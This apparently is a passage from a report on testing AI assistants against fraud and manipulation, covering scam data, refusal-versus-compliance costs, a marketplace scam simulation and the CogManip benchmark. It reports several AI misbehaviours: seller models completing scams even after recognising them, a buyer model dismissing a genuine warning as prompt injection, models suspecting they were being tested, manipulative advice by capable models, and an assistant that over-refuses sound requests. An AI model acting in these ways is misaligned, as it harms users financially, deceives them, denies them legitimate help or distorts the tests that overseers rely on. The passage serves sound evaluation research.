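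In the same study, scammers used at least two techniques in about 76% of the incidents, and each additional technique was associated with a 26% higher expected loss, so a realistic test should combine tactics instead of trying them one at a time. Scammers also reuse their resources. The largest campaign accounted for 3,809 incidents and covered all 18 types of scam in the study. If a developer trains an assistant on some messages from a campaign and tests it on others, the assistant may pass because it has already seen that campaign. Keeping each campaign entirely in either the training data or the test would prevent this.

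Testers should report wrongful compliance and wrongful refusal separately. The table compares two invented assistants, assuming, as before, that a completed fraud costs £20,000 and refusing a sound request costs £1,000.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated requests it carries out | 10% | 30% |
| Sound requests it declines | 5% | 0.5% |
| Error rate when half of the test requests are manipulated | 7.5% | 15.3% |
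| Loss per 100,000 requests if 1 in 1,000 is manipulated | £5.2 million | £1.1 million |
| Loss per 100,000 requests if 1 in 20 is manipulated | £14.8 million | £30.5 million |

Assistant A makes half as many errors on the test as assistant B. But if only 1 request in 1,000 involves manipulation, A does users nearly five times as much harm as B, because it declines so many sound requests. A single accuracy score would not show this difference in harm.

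Testers have no established correct response to the man's request, but they can check whether an assistant treats similar requests consistently. They could write matching requests to give away most of one's savings from the man, a novice monk, and a churchgoer whose relative falsely claims that the church has brainwashed him. A fair assistant would suggest that each of them get independent advice first, and would respect their decisions afterward. It wouldn't block the churchgoer's gift solely because of the relative's claim.

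### Following up after the facts emerge

The shopping experiment shows why a test shouldn't end with the conversation. Before the shoppers learned the facts, they rated the misleading assistant slightly higher than the honest one. Their ratings reflected the difference in honesty only after the researchers told them what they had bought and asked again.

A test of the bank call could do the same. Researchers can't expose participants to real fraud, but they could give each person a small sum to look after and have an actor try to persuade them to hand it over. Afterward, the researchers would tell participants about the actor and ask whether the assistant had done what they wanted. They should also follow up with people whose requests were sound but were questioned or delayed by the assistant, because those people were inconvenienced by checks that protect everyone else.

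A company could compare a deployed assistant's decisions with banks' fraud records some months later. For gifts like the man's, the company could ask the giver again after a month, a year and several years, and report all the answers instead of choosing one as correct.

### Buyers who dismissed genuine warnings

A simulation from November 2026 shows how a safety measure can interfere with a warning. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) told ten AI models to play a seller who offers free patio furniture online and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. The instructions never used the word "scam", but the furniture would never arrive. The same model also played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from trusting to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%).

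Some sellers broke off to warn the buyer. In one conversation, a seller played by Meta's Muse wrote that this was a common scam pattern and told the buyer not to send money. The buyer, also Muse, treated the warning as a prompt injection, which is text from an outside source meant to take over a model's behaviour, and decided to ignore it. The seller then asked for the fee again, and the buyer paid. Muse buyers reasoned about warnings this way in 35 conversations, and buyers played by another model, Kimi, did so in five.

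These numbers don't show how often a real shopping agent would dismiss a warning. The buyers' instructions mentioned a simulation and told them to stay in character, so they were partly following Squire's instructions when they ignored an interruption. But developers train agents to distrust instructions from outside sources, and a real warning can look like such an instruction. An assistant making the woman's transfer might find a notice on her bank's website telling customers to stop if someone has phoned them about a safe account. If its training against fraud led it to dismiss the notice as an attack, it would help the fraudster.

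An assistant can't obey every warning either, because the caller's story about thieves is a fake warning. A better rule would have it consider what following each warning would involve. Pausing to check does little harm even if the warning is false, while moving £20,000 on a false warning could cost the woman nearly everything. Testers could try the rule by giving an assistant real and fake warnings, including warnings to stop and warnings to pay.

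The simulation also shows why testers shouldn't judge safety by refusals alone. Each model played the seller 120 times. GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never refused or warned the buyer, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so only seven times. But buyers paid GPT-6.1 in advance 90 times, Sonnet 78 times and Opus 25 times. Opus usually agreed to take payment on delivery, which protected the buyer without ending the conversation. An assistant could similarly protect the woman by offering to make the transfer after she has called her bank, but a test that counted only refusals would not record that protection.

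In 133 conversations, the seller identified the exchange as a possible scam and still took the money. Squire found that these sellers tended to assess their own honesty instead of the buyer's risk. An assistant could make the same mistake with the woman by telling her nothing false but still sending her money to a thief.

In Squire, the guarded buyers paid in 21% of the conversations where the seller went along with the scam. But Squire tested only one scam and included no honest sellers, so we can't tell whether these buyers were good at spotting fraud or would have been just as unwilling to pay an honest seller. Some models also suspected they were being tested, which may have made them look safer than they are. Opus, for example, cited a payment address ending in "example.com" in nine conversations.

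### What existing tests leave out

Most of these tests measure whether the AI itself manipulates the user. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has 13 models advise a simulated user in 1,000 situations, such as choosing a product or planning a career, and a judge scores each conversation for 15 manipulative tactics. Four of the five most capable models had the highest manipulation scores. The other, GPT-5.4, scored much lower, which suggests that a capable model doesn't have to be manipulative. But the test doesn't include users whom an outsider has misled, so a model that used none of these tactics could still send the woman's money to the caller.

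The marketplace simulation includes a deceiver and a victim, but no assistant between them. The benchmark for older users described earlier tests assistants, but not specifically on manipulation. A test of the bank call needs a user, an assistant, and a deceiver who can hear the assistant's questions and coach the user to answer them. The deceiver should also be able to try again with a new story after failing, as real fraudsters do.

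None of these tests covers anything like the man's year in the group. Conversations in *CogManip* last four turns, and those in the marketplace simulation last at most 12. Researchers could write a year of messages in which a user gradually loses touch with his family, then see when an assistant first mentions the loss of contact and how it responds when he asks to give his savings away. They would also need to write a matching year for someone who joined a monastery or left an unhappy marriage, and decide in advance which differences should change the assistant's response.
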